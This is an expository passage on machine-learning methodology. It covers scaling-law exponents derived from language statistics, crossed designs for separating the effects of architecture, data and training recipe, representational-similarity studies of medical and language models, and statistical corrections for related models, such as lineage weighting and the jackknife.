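*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead derives an exponent from the text. Its three-step theory describes how loss falls with the number of training tokens P when neither model size nor computation is the limit.

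1. Correlations between tokens n positions apart weaken as n^(−β). Random error in a sample of P tokens is about P^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance n* where the two are equal, which gives n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).
2. The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n tokens, approaches its lowest value as n^(−γ).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within distance n*, its reducible loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), or P^(−γ/(2β)).

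They measured β and γ for two collections of text and obtained a prediction for each:

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (simple generated stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The learning curves of transformers trained on these texts were consistent with the predictions over most of the range tested. The theory also predicts that the curves for different context lengths collapse onto one when rescaled. For each n, the researchers measured the loss on tokens with exactly n tokens of context. When they plotted this loss times n^γ against P/n^(2β), the curves for different n lay on top of one another.

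This is a stronger test than choosing exponents to align the curves, although part of the alignment follows from how γ was estimated. Counting long stretches of text directly is not feasible, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained networks and used that estimate to rescale the curves vertically. The horizontal rescaling is more independent because it uses β, which they estimated by counting pairs of tokens in the text.

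One exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, for which the collapse looked sharper with β between 0.6 and 0.7 than with the measured 0.88. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25 instead of 0.185, but the model's overall learning curve agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this mismatch. Their experiments also reach only a few tens of tokens of usable context, far less than current large models use.

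They suggest that many deep architectures could share an exponent for a given dataset but have quite different prefactors. On this view, changing the data changes the exponent, whereas Liu and Gore expect it to change mainly the prefactors. The exponents also differ substantially. Doubling the data would reduce the reducible loss by 9% with an exponent of 0.141, 12% with 0.185, and 21% with 1/3.

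Liu and Gore propose that both accounts may be right at different stages, with an exponent that depends on the data early in training and equals 1/3 later, when the model's predictions become sharply peaked. The two exponents also measure somewhat different things, since one describes the supply of data and the other the progress of optimization. Training several architectures on both texts, well into the later stage, would help decide between the accounts. If the data still determine the exponent at that stage, it should differ between the texts.

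### Derived and measured universality

Deriving an exponent, rather than only measuring it, extends the result from the sampled networks to every network that meets the derivation's assumptions. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that a network quickly learns to use the context within n*, and they expect shallow networks to violate this. The derivation alone therefore does not establish which architectures belong to the class.

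In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) derive a form of universality using the renormalization group, the method physicists use to explain universality. The method repeatedly removes the finest details of a system, rescales what remains, and tracks which features of the original description grow and which fade and therefore cannot affect large-scale behavior.

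They start from infinitely wide networks, whose outputs follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is simple enough to analyze exactly. Such a network breaks its task into patterns, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and learns pattern k to the extent

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

where P is the number of examples, κ is the noise level in training, and λ_k measures how easily the network learns the pattern. They assume that λ_k falls as a power law, k^(−1−α). The network has then learned the patterns up to roughly

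k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α))

They add a small nonlinear term, which can represent either the effects of finite width or a change in the loss function. For the class of models they study, the term fades as P grows, and the scaling law returns to that of the infinitely wide network.

This universality holds for small departures from one idealized network. It does not imply that different architectures share exponents, because α depends on the architecture as well as the data. The result also covers only weakly nonlinear networks trained on data with power-law structure, so applying it to a large language model would require showing that the model meets these conditions.

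Direct measurements of whether exponents depend on architecture have given mixed results. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites two studies in which they did. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh studied networks that predict the forces between atoms, and found that building the symmetries of space into the architecture changed the exponents for model size, data and computation. In the other study, convolutional networks improved faster with data than transformers on artificial languages with a hierarchical structure. Bansal and colleagues (2022), however, found that data exponents were stable under several changes to the system. The first two results rule out the claim that all architectures share exponents on every task, but a narrower claim about transformers, or about ordinary text, could still hold.

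Testing the narrower claim requires precise estimates, which are hard to get. Liu and Gore cite two values for the data exponent of Chinchilla, a set of language models from 2022. The original analysis gave 0.28, and a reanalysis of reconstructed data gave 0.37. A difference of 0.09 can therefore arise without any change of architecture. Over a thousandfold increase in data, that difference changes the data-dependent part of the loss by a factor of 1000^0.09, or about 1.9. To show that two architectures share an exponent, researchers should analyze both in the same way, let the exponents vary, and apply an equivalence test with a margin well below 0.09.

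## Varying architecture, data and training one factor at a time

To find out whether architecture affects a behavior, researchers have to compare networks that differ only in architecture. Released models rarely allow this, because their developers choose the architecture, data and training recipe together. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with 18 public image models. Only one of the 18 had learned from labels, and it was also the smallest model and the only convolutional network. Its representations were among the least similar to the others, but any of these three properties could be the reason. Statistical adjustment can't separate their effects, because all three occur only in that model. The researchers therefore trained 101 more models.

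### Crossed designs

A crossed design combines every architecture with every dataset and every training recipe, with several seeds of each combination. In a small example, *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of language model with about 420 million weights, Llama (a transformer) and Mamba, on three collections of text: FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), C4 (general web text) and the Pile (a mixture of sources). The table shows the average loss on the correct answers to five multiple-choice tests after about 8 billion tokens of training.

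| | FineWeb-Edu | The Pile | C4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 3.88 | 4.70 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama | 4.04 | 4.68 | 4.78 | 4.50 |
| Llama minus Mamba | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

On average, changing the architecture changes the loss by 0.06, while changing the data changes it by up to 0.8. More than half of FineWeb-Edu's advantage comes from MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, so a different set of tests could have shown a much smaller effect of data.

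The bottom row also suggests that the gap between architectures depends on the data. With one network per cell, this apparent dependence could be seed noise, but two slightly smaller models had a similar gap of 0.18 on FineWeb-Edu.

The cheaper alternative is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. With three architectures, three datasets and three recipes, this takes 7 configurations instead of 27, but it cannot detect interactions. It also uses runs less efficiently. Suppose that there are three factors with two options each, and that seed noise has a standard deviation of σ. A crossed design with one run in each of its eight cells compares four runs with four others for every factor, so the standard error of each effect is

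σ √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71σ

If eight runs are split evenly among a baseline and three variants, each comparison with the baseline uses two runs against two and has a standard error of σ, the standard deviation across runs. Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. In a crossed design with eight runs, an interaction is the difference between two gaps and has a standard error of 1.41σ, so measuring it as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs.

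### One recipe for every architecture

Using the same recipe for every architecture seems fair, but it can favor the one that the recipe happens to suit. In this invented example, two architectures reach these losses at three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.28 | 3.45 |
| 0.001 | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| 0.003 | 3.33 | 3.21 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, architecture A is better by 0.11, but at 0.003, architecture B is better by 0.12. When each uses its best rate, the gap is only 0.01. A researcher who used one rate for both would mistake an interaction between architecture and learning rate for a difference between architectures. The experiments on data collapse had a similar problem when MLPs of different widths did not use suitably scaled learning rates.

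Because one training recipe may suit some architectures better than others, researchers usually tune each architecture separately, with the same number of trials and equally wide hyperparameter ranges. The number of trials should be equal because the best of 100 will usually beat the best of 10. Researchers should choose settings by loss, since choosing them by the similarity under study could create the agreement the study is meant to test. With separate tuning, the claim is about architectures trained with their own best recipes instead of one shared recipe. Reporting both comparisons shows how much the recipe matters.

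Excluding failed runs can bias a comparison. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with Adam and AdamW but left Adam out of the analysis because most of its runs did not converge. Adam might have converged with other settings. Their conclusion that optimization hardly matters therefore covers only AdamW, with two learning rates, two schedules and two strengths of weight decay.

### Data and the relation between losses

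The main subject of *LLMs on the Line* is the relation between a model's losses on two collections of text. Both losses fall during training, and together they trace a curve that the researchers describe by

L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the losses on the two collections, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on the given data could reach on each, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints, typically 200 to 800 for each curve. Many checkpoints come from the same run, so there are far fewer than 6,000 independent networks.

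They then changed one factor, trained new models, and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. The baseline was Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu. The last column shows the area between the baseline's curve and the curve for the changed setting, with loss measured in bits per byte of text.

| Factor | Options in the study | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | FineWeb-Edu, C4, versions of the Pile | 0.22 |
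| Architecture | Llama, GPT, Mamba | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000 tokens | 0.01 |
| Model size | 59 million to 420 million weights | 0.02 |
| Context length | 1,024 to 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimization | AdamW with different settings | 0.02 |

The researchers calculated these areas over an interval of 2 bits per byte. Dividing by that width gives an average gap between curves of 0.11 when the data changed and 0.01 when the architecture changed. They conclude that the training data mostly determine the relation between losses, and that Llama and Mamba scale almost identically when trained on the same data.

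The paper is less consistent about the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The version in the 2025 conference proceedings calls the tokenizer's effect minor in the results and negligible in the conclusion, but one sentence contrasts architecture with "pretraining data and tokenizer", as if both had a strong influence. The area of 0.01 supports describing the tokenizer's effect as small.

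If two architectures share a curve, models trained on the same data to the same training loss should also have similar test losses. The architectures can still learn at different speeds. If one needs twice as much computation to reach a given training loss, its checkpoints move along the curve more slowly but can still lie on it. The shared curve is therefore little help in judging which architecture takes less computation to train.

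In one exception, some public models deviated from the researchers' own curves even when the architecture and data matched. These models used the same weights to encode input tokens and predict output tokens, while the researchers' models used separate ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest this difference as a possible cause but did not test it, so a detail of the architecture may still matter.

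They also did not have every combination of architecture, data and tokenizer, so they compared models that matched on two of the three. This is a reasonable use of limited computation, but it leaves some interactions untested. They have too little evidence to argue that other architectures are unlikely to change the relation. Even if their three architectures were a random sample, the 95% upper bound on the share of architectures that are exceptions would be 63%.

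### Training objectives in medical imaging

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues varied the training objective, the task that determines the loss. In their main experiment, they trained vision transformers of two sizes on 121,135 chest X-rays from one hospital. Every network started from the weights of DINOv3, a model pretrained on natural images, and trained for 20,000 steps. They then measured mKNN on 2,500 images of other patients, using k = 10, which gives a chance level of 0.004. The table shows the average overlap between small networks that differed only in their seed.

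| Objective | What the network learns to do | mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| Label supervision | Predict which of 13 findings are present | 0.062 |
| Masked image modeling | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 0.411 |
| Self-distillation | Match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself | 0.571 |
| Image–image contrastive | Give altered copies of one image similar representations | 0.606 |
| Image–report contrastive | Match each X-ray to its written report | 0.653 |

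Two label-supervised networks shared fewer than one of ten neighbors, even though they had the same architecture, data and starting weights. Simple classifiers trained on their representations still did fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.797, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the image–report networks scored higher, at 0.825. The image–image networks scored lowest, at 0.734, but had the second-highest overlap.

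Before computing any results, the researchers set a rule for deciding whether the objective affects agreement. The gap between the highest and lowest average agreement across objectives had to exceed the widest spread among seed pairs within any one objective. They applied the rule in five settings, including one with a different training recipe and two with images of tissue samples.

| Setting | Label supervision | Other objectives | Rule satisfied |
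|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, small networks | 0.062 | 0.411 to 0.653 | Yes |
| Chest, larger networks | 0.068 | 0.419 to 0.587 | Yes |
| Chest, second recipe, small networks | 0.100 | 0.668 and 0.802 | Yes |
| Tissue, small networks | 0.273 | 0.450 to 0.603 | Yes |
| Tissue, larger networks | 0.360 | 0.371 to 0.468 | No |

In the last setting, the averages differed by only 0.108. Agreement between two of the masked-image networks was 0.664, but their agreement with the third was 0.365 and 0.376, a spread of 0.299. One unusual network out of three was enough to change the verdict. The researchers had fixed the rule in advance, so they could not drop that network or choose a more convenient test afterward.

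The rule is also weaker than the claim in the paper's title, because any large difference between objectives satisfies it, whichever objective scores lowest. Label supervision had the lowest average in all five settings, but in the last one its seed pairs (0.353 to 0.373) overlapped with those of the image–image networks (0.364 to 0.383).

### Checking that the measure can detect agreement

A low overlap is informative only if the measure would have been higher for networks that shared more. The researchers tested this with a positive control, an experiment in which they created a known amount of shared structure. They built pairs of artificial representations from a shared part, weighted by a "dose" between 0 and 1, and a private part with the remaining weight. With 500 samples and a chance level of 0.020, the overlap rose with the dose:

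| Dose | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mKNN | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.106 | 0.448 | 0.774 | 1.000 |

As a control, they also put shared structure into the training data of small networks. At doses from 0.6 to 1, the trained networks had mKNN scores of 0.455 to 0.691. At doses up to 0.4, they scored at most 0.035, which is lower than untrained networks scored. The control shows that mKNN can detect strong sharing but can miss a moderate amount. The label-supervised chest networks might therefore have a moderate amount in common despite their score of 0.062.

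The researchers propose that training a network to predict 13 findings constrains its representation only along the directions that separate those findings, so the rest can vary. The other objectives constrain the position of every image relative to others, or require the representation to keep enough detail to reconstruct the image. In a simulation, networks that reconstructed their inputs agreed more than networks that predicted labels. The researchers did not test this explanation in the medical models.

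### The same starting weights

All the networks in the table of objectives started from DINOv3, so some of their agreement could come from this common start. The researchers therefore compared each trained network with DINOv3. For the small chest networks, the overlap ranged from 0.033 under label supervision to 0.146 under self-distillation. Except under label supervision, the networks were much more similar to one another than to DINOv3, so they had not just kept its neighborhoods. The common start could still have led them to the same solution.

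A stronger test starts from random weights. The researchers trained one network this way for each objective and checked whether it agreed more with DINOv3-based networks trained on the same objective than with those trained on other objectives. It did for masked image modeling and both contrastive objectives, but not for self-distillation or label supervision, and the difference over all objectives was not statistically significant. Their test was weak because each objective had only one random start and the networks also differed slightly in architecture. The evidence therefore supports an effect of the objective among networks that start from the same pretrained weights, but does not establish how large that effect is among networks that don't.

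The learning rate is another possible cause. It was 0.0001 for every objective, including in the second recipe. Label-supervised networks ended up furthest from DINOv3, so a lower rate might have kept them closer to it and to one another. Tuning the rate separately for each objective would show how much of the gap remains.

### New patients and new seeds

The researchers also split the patients at random into two disjoint groups and trained image–image contrastive networks on each, using two seeds. In this small crossed design, each score measures the agreement between two networks. The top-left value in the table is 1 because it compares a network with itself.

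| | Same seed | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients | 1 | 0.594 |
| Different patients | 0.780 | 0.590 |

Changing only the patients lowered the overlap to 0.780, while changing only the seed lowered it to 0.594. Once the seeds differed, also changing the patients made almost no difference. The main network's starting weights were the same, so the seed must have acted through the other random choices it controls, including the starting weights of the small output network added for training. The study does not identify which of these choices mattered.

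Each value below 1 is an average over only two pairs. The change in data was also mild, because two random groups of patients from one hospital provide similar images. The result does not show that the seed would matter more than a change of hospital, scanner or kind of image.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that their result extends an earlier finding on natural images. Ciernik and colleagues had tested whether models that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another, and found that this consistency depends more on the training objective than on the architecture or training data. The medical study measured whether separately trained networks agree, rather than whether their similarity scores are stable across test images.

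### Overlap in data and tasks

Changing a dataset can mean replacing some examples with others of the same kind, as in the experiment with two groups of patients. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, each on its own dataset, and varied the proportion α of examples the two datasets shared from none to all. The networks were image classifiers, small language models and variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them. CKA between the paired networks generally rose with α, with a few exceptions among the autoencoders.

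Overlap between tasks is harder to isolate. If two classifiers learn more of the same categories, they also see more of the same photographs. To separate the two, the researchers created a collection of images that each contain a colored shape and a digit. Both networks in a pair trained on identical images, but the labels differed:

| Task overlap | Labels for network 1 | Labels for network 2 | Number of categories |
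|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shape | Digit | 8 and 10 |
| Partial (one example) | Shape and digit | Shape and color | 80 and 80 |
| Full | Shape, digit and color | Shape, digit and color | 800 and 800 |

CKA rose with task overlap even though the images stayed the same. But the number of categories also rose, from about ten to 800. Networks that learn finer distinctions may be more alike for that reason alone, as the proposed explanation of the medical results would predict. A useful control would be a pair of networks that both learn only the eight shapes, because their tasks would overlap fully but have few categories. The study did not include such a pair.

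When the researchers instead varied how many categories two classifiers shared, CKA usually rose with overlap. For two of the image datasets, though, networks with less overlap had higher CKA on the kind of images they had trained on. The researchers attribute this to representations spreading out more when overlap is high, but they did not test that explanation with a separate intervention.

The mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.360 for data, 0.566 for tasks and 0.747 for both together. A higher value does not necessarily mean a larger effect. If overlap raised CKA from 0.800 to 0.801 without any noise, the mutual information would be as high as if it raised CKA from 0.2 to 0.9. The experiments also used different images and models, and the one on tasks alone used only one architecture. The evidence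 that each kind of overlap can increase similarity is therefore stronger than the evidence about which matters more.

### Predictions during training

In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 networks on the same dataset, CIFAR-10, and varied the architecture, size, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, image alterations and seed. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 models after they removed runs with numerical errors.

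Each model assigns probabilities to ten categories for each of 50,000 training images. Since the ten probabilities add up to 1, nine numbers per image are enough, so a model is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers measured the distance between models u and v by

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(p_u(c | n) p_v(c | n))

where N is the number of images and p_u(c | n) is the probability that model u gives to category c for image n. The distance is zero when all the probabilities match. A model that considers all ten categories equally likely is at a distance of ½ log 10, or about 1.15, from the correct answers.

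The researchers then looked for a few dimensions that preserve the distances between models. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure by their measure, and 50 captured 98%. In a smaller ImageNet experiment with three architectures, three dimensions captured 84%. The networks' predictions therefore covered only a small part of the space of possible predictions.

The networks did not all follow the same path during training. The researchers compared paths by matching models on progress, which measures how far a model has moved from assigning every answer equal probability toward giving the correct answers. This removes differences in speed, much as rescaling the time axis does for loss curves. Among networks that reached zero training error, the paths clustered mainly by architecture and then by optimization method, while seeds made little difference. Larger networks followed nearly the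 same paths as smaller ones with a similar architecture, but moved along them faster.

### How the task could produce a common path

The task may explain much of this pattern. Every network starts training with nearly equal class probabilities, and successful training ends close to the correct labels, so the paths start and end at nearly the same points. The paths could differ more on test images, where networks do not all reach the correct answers. On those images, three dimensions captured only 63% of the structure, and the architectures were easier to tell apart.

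The data could also constrain the route between the ends. For a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error, the error divides into independent patterns that each shrink at a constant rate:

e_i(t) = (1 − ηλ_i)^t e_i(0)

The λ_i come from the correlations among the inputs, so they are a property of the data. Suppose η = 1 and four patterns have λ values of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005. After 100 steps, the model has removed almost all of the error in the first two patterns, 39% in the third and 5% in the fourth. Patterns with smaller values have hardly changed. The model's path therefore stays close to a few dimensions, whatever its starting weights.

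Deep networks are not linear, so this calculation only shows how data could produce such a path. Mao and colleagues provide some indirect support. The shortest path from equal probabilities to the correct labels also lies mostly within the leading dimensions, although none of their networks follows it. They argue from this that the low dimensionality is not simply a result of gradient-based training. They also trained some networks on random labels first, which moved them far from the usual starting point. When these networks were trained on the correct labels, their paths quickly merged with the others.

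A more direct test would vary the data while keeping the networks and optimizers fixed. If the task is responsible, the number of dimensions should change with the data. Comparing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments can't test this because they also differed in their sets of architectures and number of models.

### Why the studies rank the factors differently

The four studies appear to disagree about what makes networks alike, but they measured different behaviors and varied different factors.

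| Study | Behavior | Factors with a wide range | Factors fixed or barely varied | Strongest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayilvahanan and colleagues | Relation between losses | Text collection, architecture | Optimizer, training objective | Text collection |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues | Nearest neighbors | Training objective | Learning rate, type of architecture | Training objective |
| Li and colleagues | CKA | Shared examples, shared labels | Architecture within each pair | No clear ranking |
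| Mao and colleagues | Predictions during training | Architecture, optimizer | Dataset | Architecture |

Architecture had the largest effect in the study by Mao and colleagues partly because every comparison used the same images. If they had also trained networks on different labels for those images, the networks would have ended training in different places, and data could easily have had the largest effect. *LLMs on the Line* did vary the data, and found that replacing one text collection with another had a large effect, while removing duplicates from the Pile had only a slight one.

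The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how widely the study varies it. Suppose data and architecture contribute equal variance in one study, so each explains half of the total. If a second study uses datasets whose effects lie twice as far apart, the variance from data quadruples and its share rises to 80%, although neither factor works differently. Researchers should therefore report the effect of a specific change, such as replacing C4 with FineWeb-Edu, instead of a general ranking of data and architecture.

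Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that architectures trained on the same data may also learn very similar representations, but leave the question open. They could test this by computing mKNN between their Llama and Mamba models on the same texts. The answer is hard to guess, because the label-supervised networks in the medical study shared few neighbors even though they had the same data and architecture.

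## Accounting for shared data, optimizers and recipes

Most comparisons rely on released networks, which can come from different companies and still be alike because of something in their history.

| Common cause | How it makes networks alike | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping data | They learn from the same documents or images, including the same errors | Networks trained on separate collections |
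| Inherited weights | One network starts from another's weights | Networks trained from random weights |
| Distillation | One network learns to imitate another, or both imitate a third | Students of different teachers |
| Optimizer | The same learning rule favors the same kind of solution | Networks trained with another rule |
| Copied recipe | They share a loss, image alterations, a schedule and often code | Networks trained with a different recipe |
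| Selection of architectures | Developers keep only designs that suit current hardware and recipes | Unusual or abandoned designs |

### Imitation, optimizers and surviving designs

Distillation can make two networks as similar as inherited weights do. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared networks by the directions between inputs. They rescaled each network's activations and rotated one network's onto the other's. If a_i and b_i are the resulting activations for input i, their measure is the average over pairs of inputs of

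cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j)

They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and compared the result with the original. They also trained an ordinary image classifier to imitate CLIP in two ways. In feature distillation, the classifier copies CLIP's activations, while in relational distillation it copies only which images CLIP represents as similar.

| Network compared with the original CLIP | Similarity in the deep layers |
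|---|---|
| Classifier before distillation | 0.48 |
| Classifier after feature distillation | 0.62 |
| Classifier after relational distillation | 0.74 |
| Fine-tuned copy of CLIP | 0.72 |

After relational distillation, the classifier was about as close to CLIP as the fine-tuned copy was, although the classifier never received CLIP's weights. A check for shared starting weights would miss this relationship. Language models can even be trained on another model's outputs by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text that models wrote.

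A model with two weights illustrates the effect of a shared optimizer. Suppose it predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, x = (2, 1) and y = 5. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fit the example perfectly. Starting from zero, gradient descent always moves the weights in the direction of the input, so it ends at (2, 1). Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so both weights take equal steps and end at (5/3, 5/3). For the new input (1, −1), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. All runs that start near zero and use the same optimizer will nearly agree, but the agreement comes from the optimizer, since the data allow infinitely many solutions.

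Many of the studies described so far used only Adam or AdamW, including those on loss curves and on the relation between losses. All 101 networks that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained used AdamW, so their results can't show whether the same behavior would appear under a very different optimizer. Mao and colleagues did vary the optimizer, and their networks' training paths clustered partly by optimizer.

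Architectures are selected before any comparison begins, so released networks can all share a behavior that many unreleased ones lack (see the section on populations). This can happen if the traits that let a design run fast on graphics processors and train stably with the usual recipe also produce the behavior. Collections of released models are often narrow. For example, all 44 models in the study by Shang and colleagues are transformers.

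### Eighteen medical models with nine lineages

In the medical-imaging study from the previous section, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues began with 18 public models and compared them on chest X-rays, tissue samples, skin images, retinal photographs and mammograms. They recorded each model's lineage, meaning a recipe or initialization it shares with at least one other model.

| Lineage | Models | Pairs within the lineage |
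|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 recipe | DINOv2, RAD-DINO, Phikon-v2, Prov-GigaPath, UNI, UNI2-h, Virchow, Virchow2 | 28 |
| CLIP weights | CLIP, LLaVA-Med | 1 |
| SigLIP weights | LLaVA-OneVision, MedGemma | 1 |
| None recorded | DINOv3, SigLIP 2, RETFound, BiomedCLIP, CONCH, TorchXRayVision | 0 |

For each of the five kinds of image, the two networks with the highest mKNN shared a lineage. Of the 153 pairs, 30 share a lineage, so if lineage made no difference, the top pair would share one about 20% of the time for each kind of image. The five results are not independent, though, because pairs that agree on one kind of image tend to agree on the others, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.90.

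UNI and Phikon-v2, two models for tissue samples that share the DINOv2 recipe, had an overlap of 0.245 even on chest X-rays, where the average pair had 0.091. LLaVA-Med and the CLIP model in the collection are more clearly related. Despite its medical name, LLaVA-Med uses an image encoder with exactly the weights of the CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images, and the CLIP model in the collection is the standard version of the same encoder. It would therefore be a mistake to count the two as a medical and a general model that converged.

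Lineage can also produce misleading trends. On chest X-rays, larger models agreed more with the other 17 models, with a rank correlation of 0.575, but this was no longer significant after adjustment for the width of the representations. Lineage may also explain the trend, because the four largest models all used the DINOv2 recipe, so seven of each one's 17 partners shared its lineage. Averaging each model's agreement only over partners from other lineages would remove this advantage.

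Comparing the public models also can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the recipe. Models trained by self-distillation agreed more with one another than with models trained on other objectives, but 28 of the 36 self-distillation pairs also shared the DINOv2 recipe.

### The effective number of models

The loss of evidence from related models depends on how strongly they correlate. Suppose that some measured quantity has variance σ² in each of n networks and correlation r between every two. The variance of the average is

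σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent networks it would be σ²/n. The n correlated networks are therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 networks and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation r | 5 networks | 20 networks | 100 networks | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

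If networks' results have a pairwise correlation of r, the networks can't provide more evidence than 1/r independent ones would. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand networks provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. A researcher would learn more from one network with a different training history than from 80 more with the same history.

The correlation in this formula describes how networks deviate together from the average of the population that the claim covers, which is different from a similarity score such as CKA. The sample may not reveal this correlation, because a bias that all the sampled networks share doesn't make their results differ. A tight cluster of results may therefore reflect only a shared bias. For example, suppose that a shared cause shifts every sampled network by the same random amount, with variance 1, and that each network also has its own variation,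 with variance 1. The correlation is then 0.5. A researcher with 20 of these networks would observe a standard deviation of about 1 and report a standard error of 0.22, but the true standard error is √(1 + 1/20), or 1.02.

Errors on test questions make some of this correlation visible, because the right answers are known. Suppose that two language models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 40. If they are both wrong on 120, the correlation between their errors is

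(0.12 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, because the second model would be wrong on 60% of the questions the first got wrong, instead of 20%.

Models can make correlated errors for reasons other than a common history. Most models get hard questions wrong, and a mistake in the answer key makes every competent model look wrong. Researchers should correct the key and compare errors among questions of similar difficulty. If two models choose the same wrong answer, that is better evidence of a common source than if both are merely wrong, especially when the answer is not an obviously tempting one.

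### Weighting by lineage

One remedy is to give each lineage equal weight, however many models it contains. The table applies this to the 18 medical models, assuming that models correlate equally within a lineage and not at all between lineages.

| Correlation within a lineage | n_eff, equal weight per model | n_eff, equal weight per lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 9 |

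Weighting by lineage gives a more precise estimate from the same set of models when those in the same lineage behave similarly, but it wastes information when they are unrelated in the behavior under study. It also makes the average describe a typical lineage instead of a typical released model.

When the claim is that all networks share a behavior, the calculation from the section on populations can count lineages instead of models. If all 18 models showed the behavior, treating them as independent draws would give a 95% upper bound of 15% on the share of exceptions. Counting them as nine lineages raises the bound to 28%. This still assumes that the nine are a random sample of all lineages.

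Climate scientists have a similar problem. Research groups share code, and some build their climate model around another group's ocean or atmosphere component. A comparison of 30 climate models therefore contains far fewer than 30 independent attempts to simulate the climate, and a simple average gives the most weight to the code that the most models share. Weighting related models less, or keeping one per family, reduces this problem. Climate scientists can also compare past simulations with observed temperatures and rainfall to see how models' errors correlate. People who compare representations have no equivalent check, because there is no correct set of nearest neighbors for, say, a chest X-ray.

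### Leaving out whole models

Statistical tests on pairs of models also have to allow for dependence, because pairs that share a model are not independent. The delete-one-model jackknife does this as follows:

1. Calculate the result from all 153 pairs.
2. Leave out one model and its 17 pairs, then recalculate the result from the remaining 136.
3. Put that model back and repeat for each of the others.
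4. Calculate the standard error, √((17/18) · Σ(θ_e − θ̄)²), where θ_e is the result without model e and θ̄ is the average of the 18 results.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested whether a diagnostic classifier transfers better between models that share more neighbors. In one transfer method, they described each X-ray by its similarity to 1,024 reference X-rays, so that a classifier fitted on one model could run on another. Across 153 pairs of models, the correlation between neighbor overlap and the classifier's performance after transfer was 0.240.

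A test that treats the pairs as independent gives p ≈ 0.003 for a correlation of this size. The jackknife gave p = 0.271, so the researchers did not claim an association. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.22, compared with 0.08 for independent pairs, so the 153 pairs provided only about as much information as 22 independent pairs. For a different transfer method, which fits a linear map from one model's activations to another's, the correlation was 0.625 and was significant even under the jackknife (p < 0.001), though the researchers had not fixed that test in advance.

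Leaving out one model at a time does not fully account for lineage. Removing Virchow still leaves Virchow2 and six other models that use the same recipe, so the result may hardly change. A stricter test leaves out one whole lineage at a time. Because the nine lineages differ greatly in size, the standard error would be imprecise and the formula above would need to be adjusted. The researcher can still report the nine results. If a correlation disappears without the DINOv2 lineage, readers should know that it depends on one recipe.

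### Reconstructing a family tree

Using these methods requires knowing which models are related, and the most direct way to record this is a lineage table. For every model, the table should list the starting weights, any teacher, the training data, the objective, the optimizer, the architecture and the developer. It should mark unknown entries as unknown, because readers can easily mistake "none recorded" for "independent".

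Even with complete records, researchers have to decide how closely related models must be to count as one lineage. The medical study lists no shared lineage for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, although their names identify them as successors to DINOv2 and SigLIP. Grouping them with their predecessors would reduce the number of lineages from nine to seven. The study also lists no shared lineage for CONCH, which comes from the same laboratory as UNI and UNI2-h.

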